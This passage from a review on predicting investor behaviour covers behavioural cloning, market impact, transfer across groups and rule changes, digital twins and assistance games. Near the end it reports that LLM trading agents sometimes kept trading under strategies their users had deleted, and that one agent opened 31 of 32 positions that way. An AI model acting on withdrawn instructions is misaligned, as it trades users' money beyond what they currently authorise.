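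Zisselman and colleagues also prove that part of the error on new tasks is at most proportional to √(I/m), where I measures how much the demonstrator's actions depend on details of the particular task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Dividing I by four lowers this limit as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks.

This suggests that a trader's clone will cope better with new situations if the trader relies on a general routine rather than on facts about particular companies. But the experiment measured whether the peg went in, not whether the clone behaved as the person normally does. If a researcher hid company names from people in a paper-trading study, the resulting clone might trade more sensibly, but it would copy how they trade without knowing the names.

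### Problems that remain with unlimited data

Trading data are scarce, which raises the question of whether more data would solve these problems. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested this with simulated robots. They wrote scripts that move blocks and do similar tasks with some features of human movement, including smooth paths, varied strategies and occasional mistakes. The scripts can produce new demonstrations throughout training, so the clone never runs short of examples.

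Three problems remained. Clones that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while clones that committed to the next 25 actions (half a second of movement) did well. Giving a clone the recent past as well as the present could make it perform worse, even though it matched the demonstrations more closely. Multiplying some of the inputs by 10 or 0.1, which changes no information, greatly affected how well the robot did its task but barely affected the training scores.

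Park and Levine also found that clones could keep improving while their fit to unseen demonstrations got worse, and that a larger dataset sometimes gave slightly worse results than a smaller one. Those experiments used fixed datasets, so they don't show that the same would happen with unlimited data.

The causes are still unclear. Choosing less often gives errors fewer chances to build up, but that can't be the whole explanation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that a clone can do just as well by choosing each action separately, using a slightly out-of-date view of the situation. Park and Levine saw a similar but weaker effect. Part of the reason may be that the demonstrations follow plans. When Park and Levine had the script make a new plan at every step, the gap between the two kinds of clone shrank but didn't disappear.

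Investors follow plans too, such as buying a position in four parts, and a clone that makes a new decision each morning might start a plan and not finish it. Committing to a plan is risky in a market, though, because news can arrive before the plan is finished. All of Park and Levine's evidence comes from scripted robots in simulation, and nobody has run the equivalent test with traders.

Their most useful result for trading may be that comparing the clones' actions with the script's, in situations the clones themselves had reached, tracked success better than the usual comparison on unseen demonstrations. They could do this only because the demonstrator was a program they could query in any situation, which isn't possible with a broker's log.

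### Trades that move prices

A clone's trades also affect the market. Buying tends to push a price up and selling to push it down, and for large orders the effect roughly follows a square-root law:

price change = Y × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume).

*LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that put Y at about 0.5. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) uses Tokyo Stock Exchange data that identify the trader behind each order, and finds evidence that trades move prices mechanically, whether or not the trader is informed.

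One investor selling 50 shares hardly affects a stock's price. But suppose a broker runs clones for 10,000 customers who all tend to sell after a 20% gain, and each clone sells 50 shares of the same stock on the same day. If the stock has a daily volume of 5 million shares and a volatility of 2%, the clones' orders make up a tenth of the volume and lower the price by about 0.32%, or 38 cents on a $120 share. The clones were trained on records from when the customers made these decisions separately, so they would treat the fall like any other, even though no news caused it, and some might trade again in response.

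Most tests of trading programs replay old prices, which don't react to what the program does. Zhang and Yu try to fix this with a simulated market in *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents* (AAAI artificial intelligence conference, 2026). The market contains ten agents trained by imitation, which they describe as a proxy for a diverse population of real traders.

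However, the agents learn from labels computed from prices, not from people's trades. Zhang and Yu divided minute-by-minute prices of a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index into rising, falling and flat periods. They labelled a minute "buy" if the price later rose by a large enough amount, such as 10%, and "sell" if it later fell by that much. Each agent learned to reproduce these labels for one period. The "expert" it copies is a hypothetical trader who knows future prices, so the agents contain no information about how real traders decide.

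A second network combines the agents' actions into a price change. Zhang and Yu trained it to match past prices, which don't show how one more order would have changed the price. They then trained a trading program in the simulated market and tested it on 12 periods of real prices. It earned 1.98% on average, compared with 0.96% for buying and holding, and its worst fall from a peak averaged 5.0% instead of 9.1%. But these tests replay old prices, so they can't show whether the simulated market reacts correctly to trades.

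To test the reaction itself, Nigmatulin and colleagues took five models trained only to predict the next message in a stream of real orders and inserted a series of 100 extra purchases or sales. They repeated each test with the extra trades hidden from the model, to separate the model's response from the mechanical effect of using up the available orders. Prices moved in the expected direction for every model on all five stocks.

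The size of the effect was less realistic. Under the square-root law, doubling an order increases its effect on the price by 41%, but in the models the increase ranged from 55% to 131%. In real markets, the effect also fades after the trading stops, soon to about two-thirds of its peak and later to about half. In the models it didn't fade, perhaps because they can process only a short stretch of past messages. If the 10,000 clones sold their shares in one of these simulated markets, the price would stay down, and every clone would make its next decision at a lower price than in a real market, where the price would have partly recovered.

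## Transfer to new people, tasks and market rules

A clone can fail even when the investor chooses as before. It can also fail when a government or a broker changes the rules, because she may then have a reason to choose differently. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised this objection to the way governments forecast the effects of their policies. They relied on equations fitted to past data, in which unemployment, for example, tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government raises inflation on purpose, workers come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and the old relation may disappear. This objection, known as the Lucas critique, applies to any model fitted to behaviour under one set of rules and used under another.

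### A falling market and a new tax

Suppose the investor whose 50 shares have risen from $100 to $120 lives in a country that taxes all gains at 20%. Each month she sells 30% of her stocks that are up by about a fifth. A clone trained on her trading record learns to sell such stocks at the same rate.

If the market falls, she will own fewer such winners but still sell 30% of them. This is covariate shift, and the clone's predictions are still right.

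A tax reform is harder for the clone to handle. Say the government now takes 30% of gains on shares held for less than a year and 10% after that, and she has held hers for ten months. She would pay $300 in tax if she sold today and $100 if she waited two months. Under the old tax she would have paid $200 either way, so her record contains no example of her waiting to save tax. The clone still puts the probability of a sale at 30%.

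An analyst who models her goals can do better if the old records show how much $200 matters to her. Perhaps her broker once added a temporary charge of $20 to every sale, and the odds that she would sell a winner fell by a fifth while it lasted. If a dollar of tax matters to her as much as a dollar of charges, a saving of $200 should cut the odds by a fifth ten times over:

(0.3 / 0.7) × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.046,

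which is a probability of about 4%. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, mention forecasts of this kind, which link people's response to a new tax to their response to past price changes. As before, the forecast works only if she takes tax into account.

The line between the two cases depends partly on what the analyst counts as the situation. If the training data include a column for the tax rate, the reform is a covariate shift too, because the trader faces a new rate but may respond to tax as she always has. The clone still fails, because the rate never varied in the training data. It therefore matters how well a method copes with situations outside its training data.

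### Predicting one group from another

Andrews and colleagues measured this with simple gambles. Participants stated each gamble's certainty equivalent, the certain sum they considered as good as the gamble. For example, someone might value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $4. The data cover 44 groups of participants from 14 papers, and 30 of the groups come from a single study of 30 countries.

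The researchers compared two economic theories with two machine-learning methods. Expected utility theory has one adjustable number, for aversion to risk. The version of prospect theory they used has four, which set how people value gains and losses and how they distort probabilities. One machine-learning method was a random forest, which Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. A decision tree sorts gambles into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a gamble has a negative prize, and predicts the average answer in each group. A forest averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The other method, kernel regression, gives the most weight to the gambles most similar to the one being predicted.

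When the researchers trained and tested each method on the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, usually by a little. They then fitted each method to one group and used it, unchanged, to predict another. The error in the second group is the transfer error. Since some groups are harder to predict than others, Andrews and colleagues also report a normalised version:

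normalised transfer error = error of the method fitted to another group / lowest error of any method fitted to the new group itself.

A value of 1 means that using another group's data did not increase the error, and a value of 2 means that it doubled the error.

| Method | Average error within a group, relative to the forest | 81% forecast interval for normalised transfer error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
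| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

The order of the methods reverses for a new group. Expected utility was the least accurate of the three within a group but had the lowest upper limit for a new one. Kernel regression, with an upper limit of 5.33, did nearly as badly as the forest.

To get these intervals, the researchers tried every combination of one training group and one test group, 1,892 in all, and left out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the errors. The interval therefore contains 90% of the errors they observed. For a 45th group they guarantee somewhat less, since that group might be more unusual than the others:

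2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1 ≈ 0.81.

The guarantee assumes that the new group comes from the same pool of possible groups as the first 44. When Andrews and colleagues relaxed this assumption, prospect theory still had the lower worst-case limit.

All the intervals start close to 1, so the forest often transferred about as well as the theories. But its largest normalised error across all the pairs of groups was 33.2, compared with 6.0 for prospect theory. The gap between the forest and the theories narrowed with three training groups instead of one.

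### New people and new gambles

Andrews and colleagues tested whether the forest transferred badly because it had learned quirks of one group that other groups don't share. They used the study of 30 countries, in which nearly all the groups had valued the same 27 gambles. If quirks were the problem, the forest should have transferred badly between these countries too, but the intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable across the methods.

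The forest transferred poorly to new gambles, not to new people. Andrews and colleagues illustrate the difference with three groups. The first group values a gamble with an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. An expected-utility model fits this exactly if the utility of money is the amount raised to the power 0.576. A decision tree also fits it exactly by predicting $3 for every gamble.

The second group values the same gamble at $4, and both models are wrong by $1. The third group faces a new gamble that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and values it at $11. The expected-utility model predicts about $10.87. The tree still predicts $3, although the gamble can't pay less than $10.

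The real data show the same weakness. In three of the 44 groups, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the forest was trained on one of these groups, its transfer error was typically about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times for the other training groups. Its training data had no examples of prizes changing, just as the investor's clone had no examples of the tax changing.

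These results support using a theory when people face something new, provided that the theory includes whatever has changed. They give no reason to expect a theory to help when the people themselves change. If the tax reform leads the investor to hire an adviser who makes her decisions, her old aversion to risk may be as useless as her old habits for predicting her trades.

The gambles were also unusually favourable to theory. Liang describes a measure called completeness, which is the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that a model achieves:

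completeness = (error of naive guess − error of model) / (error of naive guess − lowest possible error).

If a naive guess has an error of 10, a theory 4 and the best possible rule 3, the theory is 86% complete, because it removes 6 of the 7 points of error that any rule could remove. Liang reports that economic models were nearly complete in several studies of simple gambles, using a flexible algorithm's error as an estimate of the lowest possible error. A random forest could therefore predict only slightly better than those models. Participants in these studies know the prizes and the odds, whereas an investor has to guess both, and nobody knows how complete any theory of her trades is.

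### Adding a theory to a learning program

Researchers can also give a learning program a theory to start from. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a competition to predict people's choices between two gambles. Teams could train their models on 210 choice problems. The organisers tested the models on 60 new problems and published people's choices in those only after the deadline.

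The winning program combined many decision trees and used inputs from a theory called BEAST. According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, BEAST simulates 4,000 people, each of whom adds up the difference between the two gambles' estimated average payoffs, the difference between a few outcomes they imagine from each gamble, and random noise. The program received 13 features that describe the theory's ingredients, along with BEAST's own prediction for each problem. Its predictions got worse when Plonsky and colleagues removed either the features or BEAST's prediction.

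Each model's accuracy score is the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person better than the model does. The winner scored 23.7. A version of BEAST with no machine learning came second with 22.7, and the difference could be due to chance. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20, with 15.2.

The choice of theory made a large difference. On problems with stated odds and no feedback, BEAST scored 15.2 on its own, while the best version of prospect theory scored 7.2. Giving each theory's predictions to a random forest raised these scores only to 16.8 and 7.6. Prospect theory had transferred well between groups in the certainty-equivalent data, but this competition included many problems that researchers had designed to expose the weaknesses of standard theories. A theory that transfers well between groups in one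 task may therefore predict poorly in another.

The published version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), reports that the combined model, BEAST-GB, predicted choices better than neural networks and generalised to experimental settings outside its training data. Adding behavioural theory helped even when data were plentiful and the theory alone did poorly. This is good evidence for combining theory with machine learning, but the main part of the competition concerned the share of people who choose each gamble, which is easier to predict than what a broker's individual client will do.

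The source of the data can also matter. *Modelling dataset bias* compared models trained on laboratory choices with models trained on a large set of online choices. When one gamble was clearly better than the other, the online participants chose more randomly than the laboratory participants, probably because their decisions were noisier. A network trained on the laboratory choices transferred better to the online choices once the researchers added such noise. A model trained on volunteers trading virtual money could have a similar problem, because it might learn carelessness that disappears when people trade with their savings.

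*Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a related method in finance, in which a neural network is trained first on data simulated by an economic model and then on real data. The network predicted the prices of options, which are rights to buy or sell something at a fixed price, much better than either the economic model or a network trained only on real data. It predicted market prices rather than the choices of particular investors, but an analyst could use the same method for the tax reform by training a network on simulated investors who face many different tax rates, then adjusting it to a real client's trades. The network's response to a new rate would still come mostly from the simulated investors, so it would be only as good as the theory behind them.

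### Centaur

BEAST covers choices between gambles. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, set out to predict behaviour in any experiment that a researcher can describe in words. They collected 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including memory tests, games of chance and learning tasks, and wrote out each experiment as text. They built their model, Centaur, by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict these choices.

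Binz and colleagues tested it on people and tasks missing from its training data. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better). The specialised models are theories that psychologists had developed for each kind of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
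| A game with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means that a model typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice the person made, and a score of 0.56 means 57%. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the task's structure the same. In the game with three options, the specialised model typically assigned the actual choice a probability of only 38%, compared with 33% for guessing. Centaur's training data included games with two options and with more than three, so the three-option game was less new to it than the table suggests. Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

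These are broader tests of transfer than any that researchers have run on traders. But in most of them, Centaur's input included the person's earlier choices. Psychologists have since asked how much it relies on those choices and how much on an understanding of the task.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this by changing the text Centaur received in the four tasks on which it had done best. One version removed the instructions but kept the description of each round. Another replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. A third deleted everything except the sequence of keys the person had pressed.

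Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when its instructions were missing or false. It did so on two of the four when given only the sequence of keys. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers, and doesn't truly understand instructions.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Centaur did significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered versions, so the instructions did affect its predictions. The order to press J is also a strange test for a model meant to predict people. The people in the record had never received that order, and after a few rounds the text showed them pressing other keys, so it would be reasonable to stop expecting them to press J.

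The third version is more troubling, because a string of key presses contains no information about payoffs or goals. On two tasks, the model given only that string still outperformed theories that psychologists had built for those tasks. The persistence baseline did well in the paper-trading study for much the same reason: earlier choices help predict later ones. An experiment's instructions are its rules, so a model that predicts mainly from earlier answers may react too little when a researcher changes the instructions.

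### Predicting the next choice and producing a whole sequence

To forecast what an investor will do under a tax that doesn't exist yet, a model has to produce months of trades without any real trades to correct it. Centaur's scores for predicting people's next choices are little help in judging whether it can do this. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, using a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. For 50 rounds the first machine pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and then the odds swap.

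Like the persistence baseline, a rule that usually repeats the player's last choice predicts most rounds correctly but fails when used to play the game, because nothing in it directs a switch to the better machine after the swap.

Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play this game 32 times. On average it shifted only weakly to the better machine, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without the extra training was worse at predicting individual choices but adapted more like the target player. That player was a simulated learner, so this part of the study shows a gap between predicting and playing but doesn't show how far Centaur is from people.

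The other two tests used human data. In one, people first see the results of four choices between two slot machines, then choose freely either once or six times. People with six choices left are more willing to try the machine that looks worse, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur had trained on this task and predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model. But when it played by itself, the number of remaining choices didn't affect it the way it affects people, and it didn't improve over the six rounds as they do.

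Binz and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about the same task. In their simulations, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. The teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed from round to round, and a player can earn a normal total while exploring at the wrong times. That doesn't fully explain why only Binz's team found human-like exploration. A simple mistake in the set-up is less likely because Binz gave Namazova and colleagues feedback on how to use and evaluate Centaur.

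The last test was a card-sorting task that wasn't in Centaur's training data. Players have to work out a hidden rule, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model, and when it played by itself it kept following the old rule far more often than people do. This test is the closest of the three to a change in market rules, although an investor usually hears about a new tax in advance, while these players had to discover the change from their mistakes.

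### Tests on real investors

Few researchers have tested whether a model of investors stays accurate through a crisis, in another country or under a new market rule. The laboratory results suggest how such a model might fail, but they can't show how often it fails in markets.

Crises have received the most attention. The networks in *Mimicking Finance* stayed about equally accurate through past crises, but Cohen and colleagues kept retraining them on recent data. Scholl, Calinescu and colleagues ran a harder test, using a model trained on data up to 2018 to predict funds' portfolios from 2020 to 2024, a period that included the pandemic and a steep rise in interest rates. The model was barely more accurate than assuming that funds made no trades, so the result can't show whether much of what the model had learned about how managers trade still applied.

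There is some evidence that investors' habits depend on the state of the market. Yeung and colleagues found that past losses slightly strengthened the disposition effect among the Chinese investors they tracked. A model trained only on data from the boom would therefore probably underestimate the effect a little in the bust that followed.

The evidence for transfer between countries is mainly that investors in different places share habits, such as the reluctance to sell losing stocks that researchers have found in the United States, Finland and China. These shared habits make it plausible that a model could transfer, but they don't establish how accurate it would be. A researcher could test this by using the disposition effect that Odean measured in the United States to predict sales in Finland, then comparing the error with that of a model fitted to Finnish accounts. The Chinese investors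 who changed as they gained experience are a reason to expect differences even between groups in the same country.

Rule changes are the most direct test of the Lucas critique, but the existing evidence about them is indirect. Investors respond to tax, since they sell more of their losing stocks in December. Vanguard's clients also acted on their expectations more strongly in accounts where selling didn't trigger tax. An analyst could run a rough test by fitting a model to such a client's tax-sheltered account and using it to predict what she does in her taxable one. But a failed prediction might have nothing to do with tax if she uses the accounts for different purposes, for example keeping her pension in one and trading for fun in the other.

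A real reform would be a better test. Private investors in Germany paid no tax on gains from shares bought before 2009 if they held them for more than a year. On shares bought from 2009 onwards, they paid a flat 25% tax on gains, however long they held them. A researcher with German brokerage records could train a clone and a utility-based model on trades up to 2008, freeze both, and compare their predictions for 2009 with a persistence baseline. If investors had been delaying sales until their gains were tax-free, the clone should wrongly predict that they would do the same with shares bought under the new rules.

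The reform came during a financial crisis, which could have changed investors' behaviour by itself. But shares bought before 2009 kept the old tax treatment. In autumn 2009, many investors would have owned some shares bought the previous autumn, with a tax-free date approaching, and others bought that spring, with no such date. Comparing the two within the same account would separate much of the tax's effect from that of the crisis.

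Even a clear result would describe only one reform. Andrews and colleagues point out that their method could produce forecast intervals for policy changes if researchers had before-and-after data from a collection of comparable cases. If a tenth reform resembles nine earlier ones, it has a one in ten chance of having the largest forecast error. An analyst could then use the largest of the nine earlier errors as an upper limit and expect it to hold 90% of the time.

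## Adding interviews, experiments and feedback

A broker who wants to understand a client can ask her what she expects and wants, run an experiment, or let her correct a program that trades for her. None of these methods requires waiting for a tax reform.

### Asking people what they expect and want

An investor with half her savings in a stock fund may be relaxed about risk and expect an excess return of 4%, or be cautious and expect 8%. Asking what return she expects would show which is true, if she answers accurately. Asking about her plans can also reveal facts that no trade would show, such as a deposit on a flat due in March.

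Brokers already ask some of these questions. The questionnaire that Wang and colleagues gave their ten participants follows European and US rules on checking whether an investment suits a client. But only a few percent of the Vanguard clients answered the survey, and the investment decisions of those who did only weakly reflected the returns they said they expected.

Public statements are harder to interpret. In *Talking to Digital Twins*, Bowles, Duch and Sorescu (2026) studied people who discuss stocks on X. Someone who doesn't mention a stock may have no view on it, be unsure, or think a post would attract no attention. The researchers therefore built a "digital twin" of each person, a language model that answers as them, and regularly asked it which large stocks to buy, hold or sell.

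When the person recommended a stock on the same day, the twin agreed 91.5% of the time, although it had the account's recent posts to work from. In 84.8% of the observations, the person had said nothing about the stock, so nobody could check the twin's answer. These answers helped predict returns over the next ten trading days, which suggests they contain information about the stocks but doesn't show that the person believed them. Bowles and colleagues accept that a twin represents a public persona, not someone's private beliefs or holdings.

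### Simulating people from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a long interview adds. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants then answered a long-running survey of attitudes and a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. In a revised analysis, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 answer as each person, using different sets of information about them.

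| Information used | Survey answers correct | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in the games, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Always giving the most common survey answer would be right 59.3% of the time, so the interview added about ten percentage points and demographics only one. The interviews didn't help in the games, which are closer to trading because participants had money at stake. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, about the same as the simulations' error. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews bring out the values people express, but not how they act on them when money or reputation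 is at stake.

The gain on the survey also depended on what people had talked about. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. An interview about someone's childhood would probably reveal little about when she sells shares. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, but a shorter interview might be enough, since a random fifth of each transcript still gave 67.1% accuracy. Several of the researchers have since founded companies that develop such simulations.

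A test on less familiar questions had weaker results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the people in 19 new studies. These covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. Accuracy was defined as 1 minus the average error, with error measured as a fraction of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model that knew only demographics, 0.734 for one that knew nothing about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's was only 0.20, though this was higher than the 0.145 from demographics alone. The extra information about each person therefore helped to rank people but hardly brought the predictions closer to their actual answers.

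The studies' different models probably don't fully explain their different results, because Peng and colleagues also tried several newer models without much improvement. Peng and colleagues also asked questions that were less closely related to the information the twins had about each person. A twin that has to predict a trader's response to a new tax would face a similar problem.

A person's earlier answers to the same question can help a lot. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, used 6,075 ratings of optimism about the US economy, which chief financial officers gave on a scale from 0 to 100 in a quarterly survey. A language model predicted each rating from a company profile and, where possible, up to 12 of the officer's earlier ratings. The predictions varied only 26% as much as the real answers in the same quarter for officers with no earlier ratings, but 90% as much for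 those with a history.

The model's predictions were still related to the officers' real answers after adjustment for each officer's previous answer, so the model did more than repeat that answer. Graham and colleagues do not claim that it reasons as the officers do. Their results suggest that a broker might learn more from asking a client one question every month than from a single long interview, provided the client keeps answering.

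### Changing fees, information and defaults

People don't always act on what they say, so a broker may also need to run an experiment. The broker could charge a client a fee in randomly chosen weeks and compare the client's trades in those weeks with their trades in other weeks. Because the weeks are chosen at random, market news should affect both sets of weeks about equally on average.

| What the broker changes | What should stay the same | What a response suggests | What no response suggests |
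|---|---|---|---|
| A trading fee | Her view of the market | She weighs up costs | Habit, or she hasn't noticed |
| Information, such as a forecast | Fees and tax | Her trades depend on her beliefs | Habit, or she doesn't trust the forecast |
| A default, such as reinvesting dividends | Fees, tax and her view of the market | Habit or inattention | A settled preference |

These changes can also alter a client's beliefs. She may treat a default as the broker's recommendation, or a high fee as a sign of a good fund. Asking what she expects before and after the change can help detect this.

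The main cost is the number of decisions required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two selling rates, p and q, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

decisions under each condition. In the earlier tax example, the investor sold 30% of her winning stocks, and a $20 charge cut the odds of a sale by a fifth, to a probability of about 25.5%. Detecting that takes almost 1,600 decisions with the charge and as many without it, far more than most people make. A $200 charge that cut the rate to 4% would take only about 30 of each, but few clients would agree to pay it. Small changes are therefore better for measuring the average response of thousands of clients than for learning about one.

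Running the experiment on digital twins would be cheaper, but the results could be badly wrong. The twins built by Peng and colleagues failed to reproduce a default effect in a new experiment, yet showed a strong one in a classic experiment that was probably described in the underlying model's training data. In five published experiments, the twins given the most information in Park and colleagues' study exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, though they got the relative sizes mostly right.

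### Predicting behaviour or inferring mental states

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that algorithms trained on behaviour often predict the wrong thing. They imagine a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist crisps and used to buy only small bags, but the pantry orders bigger and bigger ones. It predicts eating correctly but makes its owner worse off. The owner's wants are mental states, and inferring them from behaviour requires a theory of how the two are connected. The paper calls this an inversion problem and argues that more data on behaviour alone can't solve it.

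Their best evidence comes from an audit of Facebook. One algorithm ranked friends' posts by how likely a user was to engage with them. It placed posts by friends of another race or religion lower, even though users said they valued those posts equally. People choose new friends more deliberately, and the algorithm that suggests them didn't show the same bias. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Adding time pressure by design helps separate quick, habitual choices from considered ones.

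People may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they prefer posts by friends of their own race, which weakens this evidence. The laboratory result doesn't depend on such answers, but it shows only that people choose differently when they hurry, not which choice reflects what they want.

Kleinberg and colleagues say that formal methods for solving inversion problems don't yet exist, and that nobody can measure true preferences, meaning what people would choose if they thought more carefully. But a quick choice isn't always a mistake. An experienced trader's fast sale may be her best decision. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs point to the same difficulty, that behaviour alone doesn't show which choices are errors. Telling errors from preferences matters less to a broker who only wants to forecast how many orders will arrive tomorrow.

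Partial corrections can still be useful. People tend to click on the top search results even when better ones are further down. Researchers measured this by tracking eye movements, and search engines improved their rankings by correcting for it. A broker could similarly compare trades that clients make seconds after a price alert with those they make after an hour of research. It could also ask a small sample of clients which trades they regret and use their answers to interpret the logs of similar clients.

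### Learning from corrections

A program that acts for someone can keep learning about that person's goal as it works. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The assistant starts with probabilities for the possible goals and updates them from what the person does. It has a reason to ask or wait when it is unsure, because a wrong guess lowers its own reward too.

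Suppose selling a stock is worth $100 to an investor if she needs cash and costs her $100 if she doesn't. Answering a question takes $10 worth of her time. If the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that she needs cash, selling without asking has an expected value of zero. Asking first is worth 0.5 × $100 − $10 = $40, because the assistant then sells only if she needs cash. With these numbers, it should sell without asking only if it is more than 90% sure that she does.

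Corrections are also evidence. Suppose that when a trader checks an order, she cancels it 90% of the time if she doesn't want it and 10% of the time, by mistake, if she does. If the assistant starts with a 50% probability that she wants an order, and she leaves it alone, that probability should rise to 90% if she checks every order, but only to 54% if she checks a fifth of them. An assistant that wrongly assumes she checks every order will be too confident that she wanted the ones she left alone.

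Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant of this kind for the game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The assistant uses one neural network to predict both the house and the person's next actions, then searches for the moves most likely to help. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

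In tests with a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper cut them only to 241. Real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

The method needs a good model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models that assumed near-perfect play predicted real players' actions badly. A behavioural clone predicted them well but finished 41% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real players, apparently because its errors compounded. A clone combined with planning reached 75% and predicted actions almost as well as the clone alone.

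Trading would be harder because a bad trade may take months to recognise, whereas a misplaced block is obvious and easy to remove. The researchers also trained the assistant on a collection of known houses, and no comparable collection of investors' true goals exists. An investor's goal may also change, while the house stayed the same throughout each game.

### How far written instructions control an agent

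An investor can also write down what she wants and have an agent carry it out. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of agents that the researchers' company ran. The first group, of 3,505 agents, traded cryptocurrencies with users' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. From June to August, a second group of more than 500 agents used mostly virtual money to trade perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price and have no expiry date. For both groups, users wrote a strategy and set five sliders, including risk and trading frequency, from 1 to 5.

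Agents followed some instructions closely. When users of the second system requested a level of leverage (the size of a position relative to the money behind it), the agents' actual leverage had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the request. Moving the risk slider from lowest to highest also increased position size by about 1.7 times the money behind the position.

When the text and a slider conflicted, the result depended on the software. In the first system, agents on the lowest activity setting traded on 3.95% of occasions when the text urged them to trade and 1.51% otherwise, so the slider still kept trading low. In the second, the text often overrode the frequency slider.

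Agents' choices also depended on what the software showed them. The second system listed the three assets that had risen most. Agents bought the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list, although market conditions for the two were similar. An analyst who saw only the trades might infer a preference for the biggest risers, even though much of the difference came from the length of the list.

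Agents sometimes kept acting on instructions that their users had deleted. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy and still cited it three weeks later. The developers also tried making agents state how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position at a loss. Agents did so in 45% of cases, but this did not change the size of their positions.

The same instructions can also lead to different trades. In a separate test, Barton and colleagues gave models each recorded situation three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. These differing trades may still be consistent with the instructions, because a strategy such as "follow strong trends" allows many trades. A single trade by an agent is therefore weak evidence of what its user wanted.

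These results come from the systems' operator, and only the test of the list isolates a cause. Still, they suggest that anyone inferring an investor's goals from her agent's trades also needs to know the agent's settings, instructions and screen contents.

### A test plan for one trader's clone

Suppose the investor who sells 30% of her winning stocks each month lets her broker test a clone of her. The broker trains it on two years of her records and her answers to a short interview, then stops all training. For the next six months (about 125 trading days), the clone records a prediction and a reason for it each morning before the market opens. If the clone is built on a language model, predicting in advance ensures that it has not already seen later news in training.

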